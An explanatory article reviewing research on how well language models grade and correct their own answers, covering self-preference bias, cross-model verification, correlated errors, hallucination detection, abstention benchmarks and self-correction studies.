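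A study with a similar control found a far larger bias in a newer model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, then ran the tests to check. For the failed tests, they divided how often a judge wrongly said its own programs had passed by how often it made the same error for programs from unrelated models. A judge with no self-preference would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to 1 for several other judges.

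GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' programs. For example, if it wrongly passed 1% of their failed tests, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 20% of its own.

This, too, may have an explanation other than favouritism. GPT-5's failed programs contain faults that it missed when writing the code, and it may miss them again when tracing it. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists after they account for difficulty, but a fault can be hard for GPT-5 to spot without being hard for other models.

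A developer who wants to catch errors cares less about why a judge accepts a wrong answer than about whether it does. Although the baseline used by Roytburg and colleagues excludes from the measured bias the mistakes that the judge makes about everyone's work, the judge still accepts its own wrong answer in those cases. Asking it to be impartial wouldn't help if it doesn't know which answer is right, but a grader that makes different mistakes might.

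### Verification within and across model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and some had no chat or reasoning training. The nine task sets covered mathematics, logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. Models reasoned step by step both when solving problems and when grading answers.

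The researchers measured how much a grader helps by its verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

By this measure, the gain is about one percentage point when Gemini grades its own riddle answers and about seven when Mistral-Saba grades its own. If a model keeps producing new answers until the grader accepts one, its accuracy should eventually rise by about the amount of the gain. Lu and colleagues checked this on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted and actual gains agreed well.

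On average, models gained least from grading their own answers, more from grading those of related models, and most from grading those of other families. Models that were more accurate at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their relatives more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Reasoning training similarly made the Qwen models accept their own wrong answers more often, but made them more useful to other families.

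The trend for strong models has a simpler explanation than bias. A strong model's own wrong answers come from problems that were too hard for it, while many of the wrong answers it grades from other families come from weaker models and are easier to spot. Its own answers also leave less room for improvement, since a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. These effects distort the comparison over all models less, because weak models grade their own work too.

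Lu and colleagues also tested the role of similarity more directly by comparing numerical representations of two models' solutions. The more similar the solutions were, the more often the grader accepted wrong answers, even when the two models came from different families. Graders also accepted wrong answers more often when they assigned higher probability to the solution's tokens. These results fit the familiarity explanation, but similar models may also fail on the same problems.

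The strongest models may gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models. The planted-reasoning experiments showed that such phrases don't prove a model made a useful check.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that mainly test knowledge. A completed sudoku is easy to check against the rules, but checking a matrix product takes about as much work as calculating it.

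### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song's second study tested whether a model from another company finds errors that the original model misses. It reused Claude's 30 documents with planted errors and Claude's new-session reviews from Cross-Context Review. It added reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A single review by GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Claude, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24% and 27%, depending on whether it saw the original request. So a reviewer wasn't better than Claude just because it was a different model.

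Combining reviewers had a clearer effect. Song counted the planted errors that at least one of two reviews found.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on 29 documents | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 documents | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than two Claude reviews (p = 0.006), but only 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Song left one document out of the second comparison because a GPT-5.4 session failed.

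Replacing one of the Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review makes the pair more varied, but it may also add a reviewer that finds more errors, and these results can't separate the two effects. In the review that Song used for the mixed pair, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, while Claude found 56. Two GPT-5.4 reviews scored only 4.1 points below the mixed pair, and that gap could come from variety or from chance.

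A clearer test would also have GPT-5.4 write documents and have both models review all of them. If a second reviewer helps because it is a different model, Claude should be more useful for documents that GPT-5.4 wrote and reviewed. If it helps because it is more capable, GPT-5.4 should be the better choice for both sets of documents.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because results varied between rounds. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used some of the best results. Across all possible combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The errors were planted, so the experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes that a writer and grader share because they are the same model.

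Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Pairing a review from each model found 85 errors, 35 of which appeared in both reviews. On average, two Claude reviews of the same document shared 52.2% of the errors they found between them, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46.1%.

They were still far from independent. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, or 62.7%, and GPT-5.4 missed 86, or 57.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the pair should have found

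150 × (1 − 0.627 × 0.573) ≈ 96 errors.

It found 85, so errors that one model missed were more likely to escape the other too.

Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. Most of these wrongly stated that a feature or tool in the document did not exist. An automatic keyword search classified the false alarms, so the count is rough.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

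Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

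Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the most accurate outside model as the grader may therefore bring back some of the shared errors that a developer wants to avoid.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates how unusual this agreement is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people taking the same test would also tend to pick those. The models may share false beliefs, or they may choose the same misleading option for different reasons.

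*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Shared errors can distort grades even when a grader has no preference for anyone's writing. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. Any wrong answer that matched the key counted as right, so models weaker than the judge got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company. Models stronger than the judge lost points when they correctly answered questions the judge had got wrong.

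A second model can catch many errors even when its mistakes overlap with the first model's. Suppose the first model gets 20 questions wrong, and the second also gets 12 of them wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 12, or about seven, comparing their answers would flag the first model's other 13 errors, though it wouldn't show which model was right. If the first model instead repeated its own answers in a new session, comparing the two sets of answers would flag none of its errors.

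## Why factual answers are hard for a model to grade from memory

Whether a model repeats its own error in a new session depends partly on the kind of question. Suppose a model has written that 14 × 14 is 197. It can work out the product again, perhaps as 140 + 56, and get 196 without relying on whatever went wrong the first time. If it has written that the Mexican-American War began in 1848 (it began in 1846), it has nothing to calculate and can only recall the date again, using the same weights that produced 1848.

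A model can sometimes check one remembered fact against others. If it also recalls that the war lasted about two years and ended in 1848, it has reason to doubt that the war started in 1848. But those facts come from memory too, and the model may not remember any others about an obscure event. This probably helps explain why, in the comparison of 37 open models, a grader was more useful for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that mainly test knowledge.

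### Slips, guesses and false beliefs

A model can get a date wrong in three ways. It may have learned the date but still give a wrong one, by chance or because of something earlier in its reply. It may guess because it never learned the date. Or it may hold a false belief and give the same wrong date almost every time. Some false beliefs come directly from the training data. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists outdated and false training text among the causes of false statements, because a model learns wrong associations from it.

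Current models still make mistakes on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

After a slip, the model has the knowledge to reject its answer. After a guess, it doesn't know the right answer but may still be able to tell that it was unsure. When the error comes from a false belief, the model has no better answer and usually no reason for doubt. Starting a new session or hiding the author's name or the reasoning trace won't help, because the session, the name and the trace didn't cause the error.

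### What agreement between samples can detect

One way to check a fact without outside help is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent samples agree with probability

P(agree) = Σ pᵢ².

If a model guesses among five equally likely years, two samples agree 5 × 0.2² = 20% of the time. If it gives one false year 90% of the time, two samples agree at least 0.9² = 81% of the time, or 82% if it gives the same second year the other 10% of the time, as the table assumes.

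| What the model does | Two samples agree | A second sample repeats a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right year 90% of the time and slips otherwise | 82% | 10% |
| Guesses among five years | 20% | 20% |
| Gives one false year 90% of the time and the right year otherwise | 82% | 90% |

Checking whether samples agree therefore catches most guesses and slips, but it marks false beliefs as correct. More samples don't help, because the false year would appear in about nine of ten and would still be the most common answer.

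The check also needs randomness, because the model will normally repeat the same guess if the software always picks the most probable token. Even random guesses can favour one answer. In separate sessions, GPT-4o favoured the digit 7 so strongly that two of its "random" choices would agree about half the time.

### False claims that a model can reject separately

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. A common explanation is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models also make false claims that they can recognise as false. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the third whether any US senator had represented a given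 state and attended a given college.

Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. If GPT-4 wrongly said yes to a question about senators, it then had to name a senator who fit. For example, it named John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked about Hale's college in a new session, GPT-4 rejected Pennsylvania and correctly named Bowdoin College. Its original reply had also mentioned Bowdoin, but claimed that Hale later attended Pennsylvania's law school.

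Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when a model's first mistake leads it to make further false claims that support it. They used three sets of questions, about prime numbers, senators and flights. When asked about their false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%, averaged over the three sets. Only the senator questions test recall, since a model can work out the others by arithmetic or from the list of flights. GPT-4 rejected 323 of its 435 false claims about senators (74.3%), compared with more than 92% on each of the other sets. GPT-3.5 didn't follow this pattern, rejecting only 36.9% of its false claims about prime numbers.

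GPT-4 accepted the other 112 false claims about senators. One was that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College. In the new session, GPT-4 confirmed the claim and added that he graduated in 1917. This looks like a false belief, but GPT-4 may have said "yes" because the researchers' question named Dartmouth. Asking several times where Smith had studied, without naming a college, would be a better test.

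The researchers also asked both models to think step by step before answering, and neither made a mistake on the senator questions. But the right answer to all 500 was "no", so the models may simply have become more reluctant to say yes.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer replies by comparing how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio of the two rates rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of the effect comes from topics that a model knows nothing about, where all its claims are likely to be wrong. In replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. The increase doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall, because the ratio also rises if a model makes fewer errors after supported claims.

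### Chain-of-Verification

If a model can reject some of its false claims when asked about them separately, it could do so before it gives a final answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. For politicians born in New York, it might list Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
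2. It writes questions that check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in New York and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account, without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The researchers varied what the prompt contained in the third step. In the simplest version, the model wrote and answered the questions in a single response, with the draft still in the prompt. In the others, it answered them in a new prompt without the draft, either all together or one at a time. In one version, the model also compared each answer with the draft in a separate prompt before the final step.

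The table gives results for the open model Llama 65B on two tasks. For lists of people with a given profession and birthplace, it shows the share of names that were correct. For biographies, it shows the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker found supported.

| Version | Right names in lists | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 55.9% |
| Draft in view | 29% | 60.8% |
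| Draft hidden, questions together | 36% | Not tested |
| Draft hidden, questions one at a time | 32% | 63.7% |
| Draft hidden, one at a time, then compared with the draft | Not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks, but on the lists it made less difference than the checking itself. The list results depend on few names, because there were only 56 questions. The final lists contained about 23 right names and 55 wrong ones in total when the model could see the draft, and about 21 right and 38 wrong when it answered the checking questions together without seeing the draft.

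Without any checking, the lists contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving names out, and the model also dropped about a third of the right ones. The biographies lost much less correct information. In the best version, the average number of supported claims fell from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

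Only 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions checking those lists correctly. The two percentages measure different abilities, since recalling one person's birthplace is easier than listing people born in a city. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* points out that models learn associations in one direction, so a model that has learned where a person was born may be unable to go from the city to the person. Asking about the fact from the other direction is probably as close as a model can come to recalculating a factual answer.

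The wording of the checking questions also matters. On a harder set of lists, with the draft hidden, 22% of the final names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues found, in examples with ChatGPT, that the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-4's "yes" about Dartmouth reflected a settled belief.

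None of these versions uses information from outside the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification can validate a wrong answer. If a model has learned the false claim that Bloomberg was born in New York, its answer to a separate question about his birthplace will confirm the draft.

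### Detecting false statements from memory

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested several older models on 26,803 sentences about people, places and companies. Each model paraphrased each sentence, then wrote a false version by changing one keyword. For example, the false version of a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey called him Irish. The model then judged in a separate prompt whether each sentence contained misinformation.

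GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered straight away and 58.2% when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, it could write down relevant facts, such as Mounsey's nationality, and compare them with the sentence. But it also wrongly flagged more true sentences, about 11% compared with 4% without reasoning, as the paper's precision figures imply. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same.

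Detection was better for well-known facts. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues also found that it caught more errors about subjects with more Wikipedia page views.

These results probably overstate how well the models would detect errors they make naturally, because the models had written the false sentences on request. The researchers tried to show that the sentences resembled natural errors by hiding the changed word and having a model fill the gap. The model chose the same false word about four times as often as expected by chance, but still in only 3.17% of cases.

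A test with natural errors gave much worse results. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) asked eleven open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia test. They then compared ways of predicting which answers were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Method | AUROC across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| The model judges its own answer | 0.52–0.57 |
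| Agreement among 5 samples | 0.61–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy over 10 samples | 0.74–0.81 |

The models judged their own answers correct about 78% of the time. With an accuracy of around 52%, that means they accepted roughly 80% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. Larger and newer models can do far better, at least when they give a percentage, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on trivia questions.

Semantic entropy is a more refined measure of agreement. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "1846" and "in the year 1846" count as the same answer, and then calculates

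entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. For the model that guesses among five years, the entropy is 1.61. For the model with the false belief it is 0.33, exactly the same as for the model that usually gives the right year. That semantic entropy still had an AUROC of up to 0.81 suggests that many of these small models' errors were closer to guesses than to firm false beliefs. It isn't necessarily worth the cost of ten samples, though, because a confidence score taken from the token probabilities of a single answer did almost as well (0.73 to 0.79).

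### Training a model to check its facts

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their own facts and abstain when the check failed. Each training example began with a model answering a trivia question. A larger model then wrote a related question, which the first model answered without seeing its earlier answer. The first model then answered the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view. The larger model judged whether the two answers to the original question were consistent, and the example ended with either an answer or an abstention.

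The examples contained false answers, which the models might have learned to repeat. To prevent this, the researchers left those answers visible but did not train the models to write them. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, with two other methods for comparison.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Abstain when samples disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
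| Train on self-checking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Train to abstain on questions it got wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |

For this model, training on self-checking worked only slightly better than comparing samples, although the trained model needed no extra samples. About half of the original errors remained after comparing samples, and 44% remained after training. Some of the remaining errors may be falsehoods the model learned, but the comparison could also have missed disagreements between samples.

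The training probably would not correct falsehoods the model had already learned, because of how the researchers chose their examples. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the answers were consistent, or if the first answer was wrong and the answers were inconsistent. A model that has learned something false gives a wrong answer and then repeats it, so the training data contained no such cases. The model learned to treat consistency as a sign of truth, but this fails when it has learned something false.

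The improvement carried over to other question sets, but many errors remained. On the November 2025 release of FreshQA, the share of given answers that were correct rose from 50.0% to 58.2%.

Training a model on examples generated by a different model family hardly taught it to abstain. Gemma 2 9B abstained on about 16% of questions after training on its own examples, but on only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5 7B. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that the examples reflected which questions Qwen couldn't answer, which is a poor guide to which ones Gemma can't.

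### Guessing instead of abstaining

Many of the hallucination figures people quote measure whether a model guesses, which is related to self-evaluation but distinct from it. A prominent example comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't use search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

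Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a for these four counts, the main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. This can be very different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

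The next table compares two models from the original test with the leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of right and wrong ones |
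|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 87% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but when the models did answer, they were about equally likely to be right. Haiku abstained much more often and answered far fewer questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score in the current results, yet it still answers instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it can't get right. It gives fewer wrong answers than the older models mainly because it can answer more questions correctly.

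The lowest rates in the current results are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At that rate, a model answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, before the new version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

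Withholding correct answers also lowers the hallucination rate. Suppose Fable 5.2 answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 incorrectly, and abstains on 9. If it also abstained on ten of the questions it gets right, its hallucination rate would fall from 12/21, or 57%, to 12/31, or 39%, with the same number of wrong answers.

A wrong answer does not always mean that the model misjudged its knowledge. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. A perfectly calibrated model that answered ten questions with 60% confidence in each would get about four wrong, and all four would raise its hallucination rate. However, models are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong, which calls for more caution than the 50% threshold.

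In self-evaluation, a model grades an answer it has already given. A model that guesses freely might still identify its guesses at this stage, and a cautious model might approve every answer it gives. To measure this on the same questions, researchers would need to have each model grade its own answers and calculate how well the grades separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What search and documents add

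A document gives the grader information from outside its own weights. A model with Willis Smith's biography can check whether he attended Dartmouth by comparing the claim with the text, without recalling anything about him, which makes the task more like checking a sum. A second model may also have the missing knowledge, but different models often share the same errors.

The biography tests by Dhuliawala and colleagues give some indication of what search adds. Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web, had 61.6% of its claims supported, compared with 71.4% for Llama with the best version of Chain-of-Verification. But Perplexity AI made over three times as many claims per biography, and it did better on very rare facts, while Llama did better on more common ones. The two systems used different underlying models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

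A model that can search still needs knowledge of its own, because it has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the original test, gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful.

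The model also has to use the documents it finds, instead of sticking to an old reasoning trace as Qwen3 14B often did. The documents can also be wrong. If the model learned a false claim from an outdated web page, a search may return the same page and seem to confirm the claim.

To save time and money, a developer might let a model search only when it is unsure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate suit this kind of system, because they can pass the questions they can't answer to a search tool. This works when the model recognises that it is guessing, but not when it has a false belief, because a model that is sure of a wrong date won't look it up. For facts that matter, developers have to require a search, however confident the model is.

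## Whether acting on self-evaluation makes answers better

A self-grade improves an answer only if someone acts on it. The simplest way to do so is to let the model revise any answer it judges wrong. This can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The net gain from a round of correction

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, flags the answers that it thinks are wrong, and revises those. The change in its accuracy is

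gain = w × d × f − (1 − w) × s,

where w is the share of first answers that are wrong, d is the share of those that the model flags, f is the share of flagged errors that it fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils by changing them to wrong ones.

Take a model that gets 90% of its answers right. If it flags half of its errors and fixes half of those, it gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. If it also spoils 3% of its right answers, it loses 0.9 × 0.03, or 2.7 points, and ends up slightly worse than before. With the same rates, a model that starts at 50% would gain 11 points, because it has more errors to fix and fewer right answers to spoil. The model breaks even when

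s = w × d × f / (1 − w),

which is 2.8% at 90% accuracy and only 0.25% at 99%.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly, then flagged 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones as wrong. Even if revision spoiled every right answer Gemma flagged, it would still raise accuracy if it fixed more than about 19% of the flagged errors. A lenient grader can therefore be a fairly safe basis for revision, although most errors would go unrevised.

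### Early gains that relied on the answer key

Several early studies reported that models could correct their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) traced some of these gains to the answer key. Researchers had compared each answer with the key and stopped the model as soon as it was right. This sets s to zero, because the model never gets to spoil a right answer, and d to one, because it retries every wrong answer. The gain is then w × f, the share of answers that were wrong times the share of those that the retry fixes, which can't be negative.

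Huang and colleagues had the model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this procedure with and without the answer key.

| Model and test | First answer | With the key | Without the key, one round | Without the key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
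| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains with the answer key may involve little correction. The common-sense test is multiple choice with five options, so a model that knew only that its answer was wrong, and guessed among the remaining options, would fix half of its errors within two retries, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed. The same caution applies to the mathematics retries that improved after falsification training.

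When models revised without the answer key, the loss in accuracy depended on the model and the wording of the request. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one round, depending on which of three review prompts it got. The test had 200 questions, so the smallest of these losses is one question. For the stronger models, the results are better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did serious harm.

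Huang and colleagues also found that an earlier study had overstated the benefit of self-correction because its first prompt left out instructions that the review prompt contained. The model had to write text that included a list of given words, and the study reported that self-correction raised its success rate from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

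The other problem was the amount of computation required. A method in which copies of a model debated their answers generated nine responses and scored 83.0% on mathematics problems, while a simple majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians in the Chain-of-Verification study. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after extensive training, often on more than 100,000 examples. The survey concludes that models can usually revise an answer given good feedback, but struggle to produce that feedback themselves.

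### Finding errors and fixing them

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically. People marked the first wrong step in all but one type of puzzle, and a program marked it in the remaining type. Several models then had to name that step or report that there was no mistake. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, was right at most 24.7% of the time.

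The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. It kept the steps before that point, wrote a different step and continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers picked a step at random.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Telling the models where the mistake was clearly helped, but more than half of the wrong answers still stayed wrong, so better error detection alone would leave many mistakes uncorrected.

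The procedure also changed some right answers to wrong ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. At the same rates, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 87%. This estimate is rough because the 6.7% is based on three of 45 right answers.

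More thorough checking doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When Tyen and colleagues had models check every step separately, the models raised more false alarms about solutions with no mistakes. The arithmetic explains why. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 18% of correct ten-step solutions:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

### Do accurate models fix fewer of their errors?

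A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix, and those that remain may be harder. Li (2026) tested this in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* with three older models on 500 of the more complex problems from a grade-school mathematics dataset. For each wrong answer, Li used separate prompts to have the model judge whether the solution was correct, identify the step that contained the error, and correct the solution with or without the location it had named.

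The last column of the table uses the formula to show how many right answers each model could spoil and still break even.

| Model | First answers right | Errors flagged | Errors fixed without a hint | Break-even number of spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 5 of 470 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 43 of 352 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 45 of 332 |

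DeepSeek fixed 16.7% of its errors, GPT-3.5 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. Li calls this an accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A model may correct a calculation slip when it checks its sums, but if it misread the problem, it will probably reach the same answer again.

The evidence for the paradox is thin, because DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 if it had fixed three more errors. The evidence for deeper errors is weaker still, because the models classified their own mistakes. Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek's errors came from setting up or interpreting the problem. No whole number out of 30 gives 44%, though four out of nine would, so the figures can't cover all of DeepSeek's errors.

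The explanation is still plausible, and it agrees with the finding that models rarely fix the natural errors they make on hard problems. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the explanation. Revision would lower DeepSeek's accuracy if it made more than about 1% of the model's right answers wrong. That threshold is low mainly because DeepSeek had so few errors to fix. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how many right answers each model would have made wrong.

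Claude fixed almost three times as many errors as it flagged. It could do this because it was asked for a correction whether or not it had flagged the answer. The product d × f describes a system that revises only flagged answers. If a model revises every answer, the overall share of errors it fixes replaces d × f in the formula, and any right answer could become wrong.

Telling a model which step it had identified as faulty didn't reliably help it correct its errors. GPT-3.5 fixed 15.5% of its errors with this hint and 26.8% without it, while Claude fixed 12.8% with it and 29.1% without it. Li states that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them and five without. A wrong location may direct a model away from the real mistake, as a random location often would have in the PaLM 2 experiment.

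### Resistance to correct feedback

If poor self-grading were the only thing keeping models from improving their answers, accurate outside feedback should fix the problem. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the answer key and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

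Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. On the AIME 2024 problems, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would reach if they used all the feedback. Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made, with and without extended reasoning. On four tests, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

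"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures, since a model can accept a criticism and still be unable to solve the problem. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of resistance. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, a model that never repeated a rejected option would need at most four attempts. Llama 4 Maverick had answered only about 86% of the questions correctly after ten attempts when the only feedback was that its answer was wrong. Detailed feedback raised this to 96.5%.

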